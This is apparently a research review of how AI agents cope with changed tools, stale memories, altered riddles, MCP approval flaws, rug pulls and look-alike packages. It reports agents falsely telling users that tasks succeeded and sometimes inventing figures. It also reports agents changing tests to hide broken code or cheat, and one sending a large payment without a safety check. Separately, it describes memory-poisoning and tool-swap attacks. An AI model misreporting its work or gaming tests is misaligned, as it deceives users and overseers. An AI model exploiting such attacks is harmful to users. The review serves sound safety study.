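Fascendini and colleagues tested recall more directly by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When the continuation matched the original more closely by one standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher for the genuine riddle and 24% lower for the altered one. This is what one would expect if remembering the old answer interferes with solving the altered riddle.

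Yet a model can remember a text without answering from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, the highest share of any model, but on the altered versions Claude scored 34.6% and Gemini scored 86.0%. Gemini's higher score therefore wasn't due to unfamiliarity with the originals.

The riddle experiment is less informative about format. Fascendini and colleagues suggest that the look of a riddle is enough to make a model search for a trick. They compare this with the psychologist Tomer Ullman's work on models that interpret images. Those models reported an optical illusion when shown two lines arranged as in a famous illusion, although the lines really did differ in length. But every altered riddle resembles both riddles in general and one riddle in particular. Separating the two influences would require new questions that sound like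 riddles but have no well-known original. Fascendini and colleagues say they haven't identified which features cause the effect.

People have a similar habit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Someone who has learned a method that works keeps using it when a simpler one would do. In Abraham Luchins's experiments from the 1940s, people practised a roundabout way of measuring out water with jars, then used it on problems with a much shorter solution. The comparison with models is inexact because the human experiments create the habit through practice just beforehand, whereas most tests of models rely on whatever the model picked up in training.

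*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) came closer to the human design by giving three older models worked examples before a mathematics problem. The examples improved accuracy but didn't change the number of steps the models took. The paper still cites the models' need for several steps where people need one as a sign of a mental set. This is weak evidence, because the examples were supposed to create the habit and the models took as many steps without them. *MedEinst* (2026) applied the idea to medical diagnosis, using cases in which a subtle detail counts against the usual diagnosis. It found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to giving the usual diagnosis anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at ordinary diagnosis but had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%, higher than some less capable models. These results resemble the Einstellung effect but don't show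 that the cause is the same.

The arithmetic experiments test more cleanly whether old knowledge interferes with new rules. O'Brien and colleagues compared problems in which familiar operators had swapped meanings with problems in which meaningless letters replaced the operators. In both versions, the model had to learn the operations from examples. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% right when the operators were letters and about 44% when they were familiar signs with new meanings. The model learned new rules easily unless they conflicted with ones it already knew. This result is for single operations on an older open model, but researchers could run the same comparison with tool definitions or contract terms.

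The two explanations imply different risks for standard documents. If models mainly recall particular texts, the riskiest documents are the most widely copied ones, such as the MIT licence, and a company's private template is safer, at least until an agent has its own record of using it. If the format creates the expectation, a routine-looking contract could mislead a model that has never seen its wording. Puzzles are an imperfect guide here because readers expect a trick in a riddle but nothing unusual in a contract or a dependency file. But the problem does extend beyond puzzles, as research presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026 found that models reviewing code can overlook small changes in familiar routines.

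## What do agents do when a tool they have used before changes?

An agent's record of its own earlier calls is often more useful than what the model learned in training, because the record covers the particular calendar or payment service the agent is using. But tools change, and some changes are silent, so the agent gets no error or notice when it repeats the old usage.

### When "attendees" becomes "guests"

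In one laboratory test by Xu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting with Frank and Paul. The agent lists them in the calendar service's "attendees" field, and the service stores the event correctly. The service then renames the field "guests". For the next request, a security review with Grace and Erin, the agent receives a new tool definition that lists "guests" and no longer mentions "attendees". It writes "attendees" anyway. The service ignores the unknown field, replies that it has accepted the request, and stores an event without participants. The agent tells the user that the event is scheduled with Grace and Erin as attendees. Without the earlier task, the same model correctly uses "guests".

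The experiment used three small services (a calendar, a task list and a mail client) and compared pairs of versions that differ in one detail. Some changes are visible in the tool definition, such as a renamed field or an end time replaced by a duration. Others change only the meaning of a number, such as when 0 means Sunday instead of Monday. The service acknowledges a request in the old form the same way as a correct one, but the agent can always search the current documentation, and it can call another tool to see what the service stored.

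Xu and colleagues gave the same final tasks to three groups of agents. One group had no experience of the service, another had valid experience from a similar task on the same version, and the third had out-of-date experience from a similar task on the other version. The agents did the earlier task themselves, and it counted only if they succeeded. Every change was tested in both directions, in case one version was easier to guess. Six models went through 12,624 episodes, including the tests of memory and remedies described below. Xu and colleagues excluded 136 of these, mostly because the agent never managed the earlier task.

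| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a number, but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Current fields, from the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Current fields, from the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, from the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |

In the first row, the documentation was incomplete. In the earlier request, the user had told the agent what the numbers meant, for instance that 4 was the highest priority on this service, and the documentation did not contradict this. It was reasonable to keep following the user's explanation. Every agent with out-of-date experience did so on its first attempt, and it could discover the mistake only by looking at the stored result.

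That excuse doesn't apply to the third row, where the agent could see the current field names. Agents without experience always used those names correctly.

Users would rarely have heard about the failures. Among failed runs with out-of-date experience, the agent reported the task as done in 347 of 348 runs with complete documentation and in 92% of runs with incomplete documentation.

Agents that had used a tool before mostly stopped checking its documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything. At most 6% of agents with experience did so, whether their experience was valid or out of date. In one run, the reasoning of the model GLM-5.3-Flash mentioned that the tool definition no longer listed a duration field, but the model kept the field anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

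Results varied widely between models. When the definition was as informative as possible and the documentation was complete, Qwen3.8-Flash repeated the old usage in 88% of runs but succeeded in all of them, because it checked the stored result after every write and corrected it. MiniMax-M3 never checked the stored result and succeeded in 5% of runs. Across the six models, runs that repeated the old usage succeeded in 94 of 97 cases when the model then checked the result, and in 1 of 184 when it didn't.

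One change, to the mail service's default recipients for a reply, did no harm. The default switched from the sender alone to everyone in the thread, or the reverse. Agents with out-of-date experience specified the recipients, so the new default never applied.

### Saved notes and longer histories

In these tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Agents can also carry experience into new sessions, so Xu and colleagues gave it to them in one of three forms: a memory file that the agent wrote for itself, the three entries from such a file that best matched the new task, or a "skill", here a reusable script with a note. They also designed tasks that required the earlier experience. For example, a user first named the members of a review panel and later asked for a meeting with "my review panel". Agents without the earlier task succeeded in at most 10% of such cases.

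| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved entries | 96% | 76% |
| Skill and note | 91% | 61% |

The agents nearly always remembered the right details, such as who was on the panel, but often entered them the old way. Notes misled them less than the conversation did. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% when the old call was in the conversation. This may be because a note leaves more to look up than a complete call does, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

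More experience made agents less likely to succeed after a tool changed. Their success rate was 46% with one similar task earlier in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. The share of agents that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, had described a similar habit, which they called experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They studied agents that answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks, mostly using the older model GPT-4o-mini. On medical records, an agent that kept only its original 100 examples got 17% of answers right. One that stored all its past attempts got 13%, probably because it kept copying its own mistakes. Storing only correct attempts raised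 the figure to 39%.

That filter would not have helped with the renamed calendar field, because the old call was correct when the agent stored it. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results on later tasks, which raised accuracy on medical records to 43% when they judged results against the correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, this method made two of the three agents worse. Results would be particularly hard to judge well after a silent change, since both the service and the agent report success.

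In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls version tracking essential for stored records of tool use but says that developers rarely implement it. A version label alone may not help much, however. When Xu and colleagues added the service's version to the memory file, success with out-of-date notes rose from 72% to 77%. Adding the current documentation instead raised it to 89%.

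### Which remedies work?

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make agents with out-of-date experience notice the change. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded, with a dash for combinations they did not report testing. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

| What the agent received | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
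|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and an update notice | 50% | – |
| System prompt: read the documentation first | 29% | – |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| The documentation itself beside the request | 99% | – |
| The stored object, returned after each write | 79% | – |
| An instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 69% |

The update notice said that the service had changed and pointed to the documentation, yet only 7% of agents searched it before writing.

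The instruction in the system prompt to search the documentation did harm. Nearly all the agents followed it during the earlier task, when the old documentation was still correct, but only 4% followed it again during the final task. They may have treated the instruction as already carried out. When the same instruction appeared beside the new request, every agent searched the documentation. This solved the problem when the documentation contained the answer, and otherwise had almost no effect.

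Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much with incomplete documentation. With this remedy, agents called the model 6.5 times per task when the documentation was complete and 10.6 times when it was incomplete, compared with about three times when their experience was valid. They also still made the mistake before correcting it, which is acceptable for a calendar entry they can edit but less so for a payment or message already sent.

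Services can make checking easier by returning the stored object after every write. This raised success to 79%, though in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent received an object that showed the mistake and didn't write again.

Agents can also copy good habits. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written example that included reading back the result, 84% of agents read back the result in the final task, and 88% succeeded. When the example left out that step, 58% succeeded. Researchers who write their agents' histories by hand may therefore make the agents look more careful than they are.

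These results come from short tasks on small, artificial services, with one change at a time. The six models were not the strongest available, and all ran in the same minimal harness. Agents in a harness with its own checking step might do much better. The tests also didn't involve an attacker, so the failure rates don't show how often a deliberate change would succeed.

### Stronger models and longer jobs

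Experience looked more helpful in a larger test. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on series of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications. The agents could save what they learned, and rediscovering everything each time would have used up much of their limited budget. The applications changed 26 times without notice. Each change made part of the agent's knowledge outdated and left the rest valid. For example, the files for a delivery service might move to another folder while the delivery rules stayed the same.

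GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 25 out of 100 without saved experience and 74 with it. On the first task affected by a change, it averaged 39 with experience, which is still higher than its average without experience, although the two averages cover different tasks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one outdated detail was enough to ruin the task, but here much of what the agent had learned remained useful. So we can't conclude that agents are generally better off without a memory.

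But the agents were slow to correct their notes. After the first affected task, even the best model had recorded only 38% of the necessary updates. Huang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed a task even when their notes were correct.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on altered versions of 123 MCP servers. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with more errors in planning and reasoning. These declines don't necessarily come from old habits, since the altered tools may simply be harder to use.

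### Real services that accept wrong requests

Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept outdated requests without reporting an error, and some commercial services do the same. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one of them for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 people when they wrote the job level as "vp" and none when they wrote "vice_president". When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service dropped that filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size range. All these requests counted as successful. An empty result might make an agent suspicious, but the error is harder to notice when the service returns a long list of mostly wrong people.

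To find out when this happens, Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 companies. When the schema included the rule in a form software could check, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in the prose description, 44 of 61 failed silently. In 110 of the 111 cases, the error came from Monid, the intermediary that passed on the requests, so the first result is better evidence about validation than about the companies. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, and the services they could reach through it were not a random sample.

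The audit of public documentation doesn't depend on Monid. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 API descriptions, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check. In a much smaller test, four of five services ignored a parameter that wasn't in their schema. The same behaviour let the outdated "attendees" field through.

Li and colleagues also gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models. These agents had no outdated experience, but they had to guess terms that the documentation didn't list. When the documentation gave only one department name as an example, the models chose a term the tool didn't accept in all 88 attempts. When the schema listed every name, they made no such mistake in 89 attempts.

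Few agents realised that they might have caused an empty result themselves. In 11 of the 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent tried another term, but it never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Validation works well when a change to a tool makes the agent's request invalid. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields, added outdated examples and put similar tools beside the right one, without changing what any tool did. On two benchmarks, these edits made the small model Qwen3.5-9B fail 67 tasks it had previously solved. A schema validator could detect 65 of the failures, and when the model was shown the specific error and allowed to retry, it recovered 52.

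The same approach could turn the renamed calendar field into an ordinary error, if the service rejected fields it didn't recognise. Xu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Rejecting unknown fields wouldn't help with a reversed priority scale like the one in the Todoist example, because the old number is still valid.

### When a check passes the wrong repair

Silent changes also affect programs that agents maintain. After a Python upgrade, for instance, a program may print "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". If an agent repairs the program, somebody has to check the repair, and an ordinary test case may not cover the behaviour that changed.

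In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. For each task, they assembled possible repairs from a menu of code fragments, ran all of them, and compared the results with hidden tests. A check using typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen after reading the release note, reduced this to 6.5%.

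The improvement was smaller for some programs that models wrote from scratch. Among gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, the share that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4%. For GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model that made few mistakes, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

An agent can catch some errors by reading back the result. If a calendar event is missing a participant, the stored event will show it. But a program can give the right answer today and fail on an input that arrives next month, so the check has to include the case that changed. Chen and colleagues found that a language model could write useful test inputs from the release notes. Testing with three inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs that passed to 7%. When the team kept only the inputs for which the model said the old result should still hold, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model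 had wrongly excluded some of the inputs that revealed the change.

### When the tool stays the same but the situation changes

A remembered procedure can also become wrong even when no tool has changed. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six models, five of them from Anthropic, on memories from harmless work.

In one experiment, the agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, it faced a simulated high-stakes task in which it should have asked the user or run a safety check. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an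 agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

The agent had saved permissions as notes in its own memory, separate from any approval stored in the harness. These notes often turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. A model classified 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

Another experiment comes closer to an altered standard document, because the new problem looked like the old one but called for the opposite response. The agent first worked on programs whose code was correct but whose tests were out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. After ten such sessions, it was given programs whose correct tests failed because the code was broken, and it couldn't edit the code. In one case, the code gave an unknown user administrator rights. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the problem. In 82% of runs with its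 own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. Without memory, it did this in 3% of runs.

In a separate set of programming tasks, the tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Similar notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on these tasks from 29% to 74%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, so a memory of this kind doesn't mislead every model.

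In most of these comparisons, notes did more harm than a full transcript of the earlier session. In the broken-code experiment, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in only 1% of runs when it had the transcripts. Xu and colleagues instead found notes less harmful than the earlier conversation. The results may differ because of what the agent needed to forget. A transcript preserves the circumstances that made a permission or repair appropriate, which a short note can omit. But it also preserves the exact form of an old call, which the agents copied when the calendar changed.

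Notes could distort judgements as well as actions. After users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their errors, Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Liang and colleagues designed their high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Planted memories

The memories in these experiments came from legitimate work, but an attacker can plant false ones. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that planted records of supposedly successful tasks kept influencing an agent across sessions until someone purged or replaced its memory.

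*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises several such attacks. In one study, assistants stored fabricated memories at a rate that reached 99.8% for one model. When an agent later retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. These figures measure separate steps of an attack, and the success rate of a complete attack varied greatly with the model and the software managing its memory.

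Checking where a record came from might expose a planted one, which is false from the start. The same check would not catch an outdated calendar call, because the agent did make that call and it worked at the time.

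## What happens when a document changes after it has been approved?

An earlier acceptance can survive in an agent's notes or in the harness, which can save a user's approval so that it doesn't have to ask again. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the user's consent as the main defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one.

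A stored approval begins with a prompt, and many prompts show users little about what they are approving. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared what programming agents display before they trust a project. Gemini CLI listed the project's MCP servers by name, Cursor CLI warned about MCP servers without listing them, and Copilot CLI asked whether to trust the folder without mentioning MCP. Prompts for single actions also vary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products display only "Allow this action?", while Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps only users who can understand it.

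The harness then records what the user approved and compares the next request with that record. The approval may cover one call, a session, a server or a whole folder. The easiest thing to compare is a name, so a tool that is rewritten under the same name can keep its old approval.

Programmers have long called this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name, but in between, someone has put a different file under that name. The fix is to open the file first and then check the open file, so that the program checks the same file it uses. With a stored approval, the gap between check and use can last for months instead of a fraction of a second, so an attacker doesn't need good timing.

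### MCPoison

Until July 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did not ask for new approval when an approved command changed. A project in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one, and teams often share this file through the project's repository. Cursor prompted the user to approve each new entry. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor saved the approval under the entry's name and ignored later changes to the command. Once a user had approved a harmless command, Cursor ran whatever replaced it without another prompt. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

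The official advisory, which Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, republished as *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. To exploit it, an attacker needed permission to change a shared repository in which the user had already approved a server, or a way to write files on the user's machine. A malicious contributor or someone with a colleague's stolen password could therefore have exploited it, but a complete stranger could not.

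Check Point told Cursor about the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. MITRE published the public record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), on 1 August, and Check Point published its report on 5 August. The release notes for version 1.3 didn't specifically mention the flaw, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. Check Point's report describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims.

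Cursor's fix compares the whole entry, so it detects any change to the entry, but not changes to the server that the entry starts. If the server's code or tool definitions change while the command stays the same, Cursor doesn't ask for approval again.

### Other programming agents

Check Point found a related flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, reported that a project could make Codex load MCP entries from the project's own files and run their commands at start-up. The first problem was that Codex never asked for approval. It also didn't check again when the commands changed, so somebody could have swapped a harmless command for a harmful one later. Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in version 0.23.0 by preventing projects from redirecting Codex to their own configuration in this way.

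In February 2026, the security company Mindgard complained in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that when a user trusts a folder in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, the approval covers every later change to every file in it, by any contributor. All three vendors closed the reports, and Mindgard itself describes the behaviour as documented and working as intended.

Approval of a whole folder is a less clear-cut case than MCPoison. The files in a software project change all day, and nobody could work if every edit triggered a prompt. But a single approval covers everything in the folder, which may include files that start programs as well as ordinary source files. Cursor's fix shows that a harness can recheck only the files that start programs.

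### Rug pulls

A "rug pull" changes a tool on its provider's side, whereas MCPoison changes a file on the user's side. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines a rug pull as a malicious change to a tool's functions, data access or required permissions after the user has consented. In the paper's invented example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that may use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider, or someone who has broken into its server, makes the tool search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

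A tool's provider can change the definition that the agent reads, or only the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. Neither change requires access to the user's project. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, traces the problem to how MCP bases trust on a server's web address or its location on the user's computer. Both can stay the same when the tool changes.

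### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification, from 28 July 2026, includes rules from McCaffrey's (2026) proposal, *SEP-2549*, about when a client should fetch a tool list again. The server now sends each list with the number of milliseconds for which the client should treat it as fresh. After that, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it, or sooner if the server sends a notice that the list has changed.

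A client could follow all these rules and still pass an altered definition to the model without asking the user. The server also chooses how long its list counts as fresh and whether to announce changes, so a dishonest provider can alter a definition without announcing it. McCaffrey considers the security risk of a misleading freshness period minimal, since clients may ignore it and fetch the list early. That is reasonable for a rule about caching, but it doesn't address whether the user consents to the changed definition.

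The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *Specification* (2025), set out a general principle that applications must obtain explicit consent before calling any tool and that users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. It acknowledged that the protocol can't enforce this. The principle doesn't specify whether consent still applies after a tool's definition changes. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks through MCP, notes that clients have no built-in way to detect such a change after approval. The list of changes in the July revision contains no rule on renewed approval.

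The same revision does have such a rule for login credentials. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must store credentials alongside the identity of the authorisation server that issued them. The client must not use them with a different server, and must register again if the authorisation server changes.

Some proposals would do something similar for tools. SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool, so that clients could detect changes and pin versions. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that builds software for managing MCP servers, the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. It isn't among the changes in the July revision. A separate draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, covers signed tool definitions, pinning and rug-pull detection, but it is also only a proposal.

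### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented real case is postmark-mcp, a package on the public registry npm that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV published a public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604*, on 26 September.

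Postmark had nothing to do with the package, which it called an impersonation that "built trust over 15 versions". The company said it had never published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. The package was therefore familiar to users both because they knew the name and because the tool had worked before.

The size of the damage is uncertain. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, at about 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. But ThaiCERT counted only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Downloads also aren't the same as users, and Koi sells protection against such packages. Removing the package from npm didn't remove the copies people had already installed, though.

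Whether this counts as a confirmed rug pull depends on how the term is defined. The provider betrayed users after gaining their trust, but Koi says only the added line changed, so the change was in the code and not in the tool definition. PolicyLayer, another security vendor, looked for rug pulls against working MCP systems and, as of April 2026, had found demonstrations but no confirmed incident with named victims. That is consistent with postmark-mcp, since neither Koi nor Postmark names anyone whose email was copied. The evidence for attacks through rewritten tool definitions therefore comes from demonstrations.

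### Pinning and signing

The most direct defense against a changed tool definition is to pin the approved version by its content hash, so that the harness requests approval again when the hash no longer matches. For example, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a toolkit that computes such a hash from a tool's description and schema.

However, a hash reveals a change only if it covers what changed. The table shows which changes each hash would reveal, assuming nothing else changes at the same time.

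| What changes | Hash of the configuration entry | Hash of the tool definition | Hash of the installed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that starts a local server (MCPoison) | yes | no | no |
| Description or schema from a remote server | no | yes | no package to check |
| Code of an installed server (postmark-mcp) | no | no | yes |
| Code of a remote service | no | no | no package to check |

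In June 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed a more elaborate scheme called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). A provider gives each tool definition a version number and signs it with a secret key. Before using the tool, the client checks the signature with the provider's public key, then looks up the version the user approved. If the version number is the same but the content's hash differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user again. A newer version also needs a new approval, while the client handles an older one according to its own policy. Once the user agrees, the client stores the new version number, hash and permissions.

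The signature makes it hard for an outsider to pose as the provider or alter a definition on its way to the client. It does little against a rug pull, because a dishonest provider can sign a harmful version as easily as a harmless one. Requiring a new approval for every change does protect against the provider, but only if the user or some other check notices what is wrong with the new version.

ETDI also lets a definition include a hash of the API contract, a machine-readable description of the service behind the tool. If the provider changes that contract, the hash changes and the client prompts the user to approve the tool again, even if the tool's description is the same. This check covers more than ordinary pinning, but still only what the provider has written down. The wallpaper tool in the example could start uploading documents without any change to its contract.

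Permissions might still stop the attack. The user allowed the wallpaper tool to use the internet and change the desktop, but not to read documents, so a harness that enforced those limits would block its document search. But the same defence would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and misused that permission.

ETDI is a design with a sample implementation, and Bhatt and colleagues report no test of how well it stops attacks. They list its drawbacks: more work for developers, delays while clients verify tools, the need to keep signing keys safe, and the need for many providers and clients to adopt it. They also warn that the prompts for renewed approval need careful design.

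### How often would users have to approve again?

Most changes to tools are legitimate, and pinning would flag those too. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers had changed their short description and 11.9% had changed something in their registry record. At these rates, a user with 20 servers would see about one changed description every six weeks and two or three changed records a month. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

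The registry's descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the definitions that agents read, so the real number of prompts could be quite different. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined the tools themselves in the published histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The histories vary in length, so these figures don't give a monthly rate, but they suggest that a pinned definition will often go out of date for innocent reasons.

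Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes were a useful warning sign, but only 5% of servers had ever changed their description, and about half of all new changes were on servers that had just joined the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking whenever the hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue.

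Some false alarms come from the checking software. The original program removed stray spaces from descriptions before hashing them. When Bharti recomputed the hashes of 781 descriptions without this step, 34 wrongly appeared to have changed. Cursor requires approval even for an added space, which is safe but produces prompts about trivial changes.

### Prompts that people approve unread

A few extra prompts a month would hardly be a burden by themselves, but they would arrive among all the other prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's role as reviewer contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the harness had approved actions automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that stops all prompts. Without such a mode, according to the paper, there can be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the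 prompts didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a prompt may show an ordinary command to run a set-up script but not the script's contents. As with MCPoison, though on a smaller scale, the user approves a file name and the computer runs whatever the file contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work, and not because they trust it more. Vendors have responded with broader permissions. Claude Code introduced its Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue, and Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or for a longer period. But each broader permission makes it easier for a later change to go unnoticed. Always-allow settings "silently widen the trusted surface", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction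 Problem*.

Another approach is to ask for approval of the action's actual effect, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and make the approval valid for that effect only. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs of this kind on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a public test for agents. The agents completed all of them, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, however, so the test doesn't show whether real people would read the prompts.

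A separate simulation assumed that each prompt in a ten-task session made the user more likely to approve the next one. Asking only about amounts and new payees kept the number of prompts down, but attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer needed a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The exact figures depend on how quickly the simulated users tired, which was a guess. The more dependable result is that an approval protects only against what the prompt covers. Attackers who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one.

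### When only the behaviour changes

Even a user who reads every prompt can't review a change that the harness doesn't detect. With an installed package, the harness can pin the code. Keeping postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, but also missed any legitimate fixes in later versions. With a remote service, however, the code runs on the provider's computers, and the client receives only the definition and the replies.

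Asking about effects doesn't fully solve this either. A prompt for each email would have shown postmark-mcp users only the recipient the agent had chosen, because the server added the hidden copy afterwards. The agent would still have received the usual confirmation that the email had gone out. Finding the extra recipient required a record that the tool didn't control, so Postmark advised affected users to check their email logs.

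## Do coding agents notice look-alike packages and altered dependency files?

Users of postmark-mcp got the package they asked for, and its developer later changed it. The problem can also start earlier, when a dependency file lists a package nobody meant to install, or the right package from the wrong source. Coding agents read these files when they set up a project, then download the listed packages from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can upload to these registries, and a package can run its own code during installation, so a wrong name can do harm before anyone uses the finished program.

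To measure how often people install a package by mistake, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded about 200 packages under names that people might type by accident. Each contained a harmless program that reported back to a university server. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, the packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 computers between November 2015 and January 2016. Bagmar and Saraf put the period at two weeks, but Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016) describes two phases that lasted about two months in total.

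Dependency confusion works with a package's correct name. Many companies keep packages for internal use on a private registry. If somebody publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, software that checks both may choose the public one. Bagmar and Saraf recount that the security researcher Alex Birsan got into Apple, Microsoft and other companies this way. In 2022, attackers used the name of an internal component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to steal login keys. The line in the dependency file can be the same one the project has always used, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the attack.

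*Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) lists three origins for a wrong package name: a user's typing error, a copied tutorial or a language model's invention. An agent doesn't make typing errors, but when it sets up a project from its files, the mistake is usually already in the text, and the agent either copies it or corrects it. The model's memory can help it make the correction. In the riddle tests, models went wrong by answering the familiar version, but with a misspelt package name, going back to the familiar version is the right response. However, a person may pause before pressing Enter and notice an odd web address, while an agent in automatic mode continues without pausing.

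### Twelve altered projects

In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested this on twelve small Python projects they had built to look ordinary, each with a different trap in its documentation, dependency file or code. Six traps used wrong package names and three used untrusted sources. The other three were a package version with a known security flaw, a settings file that redirected downloads, and an error message recommending an extra package.

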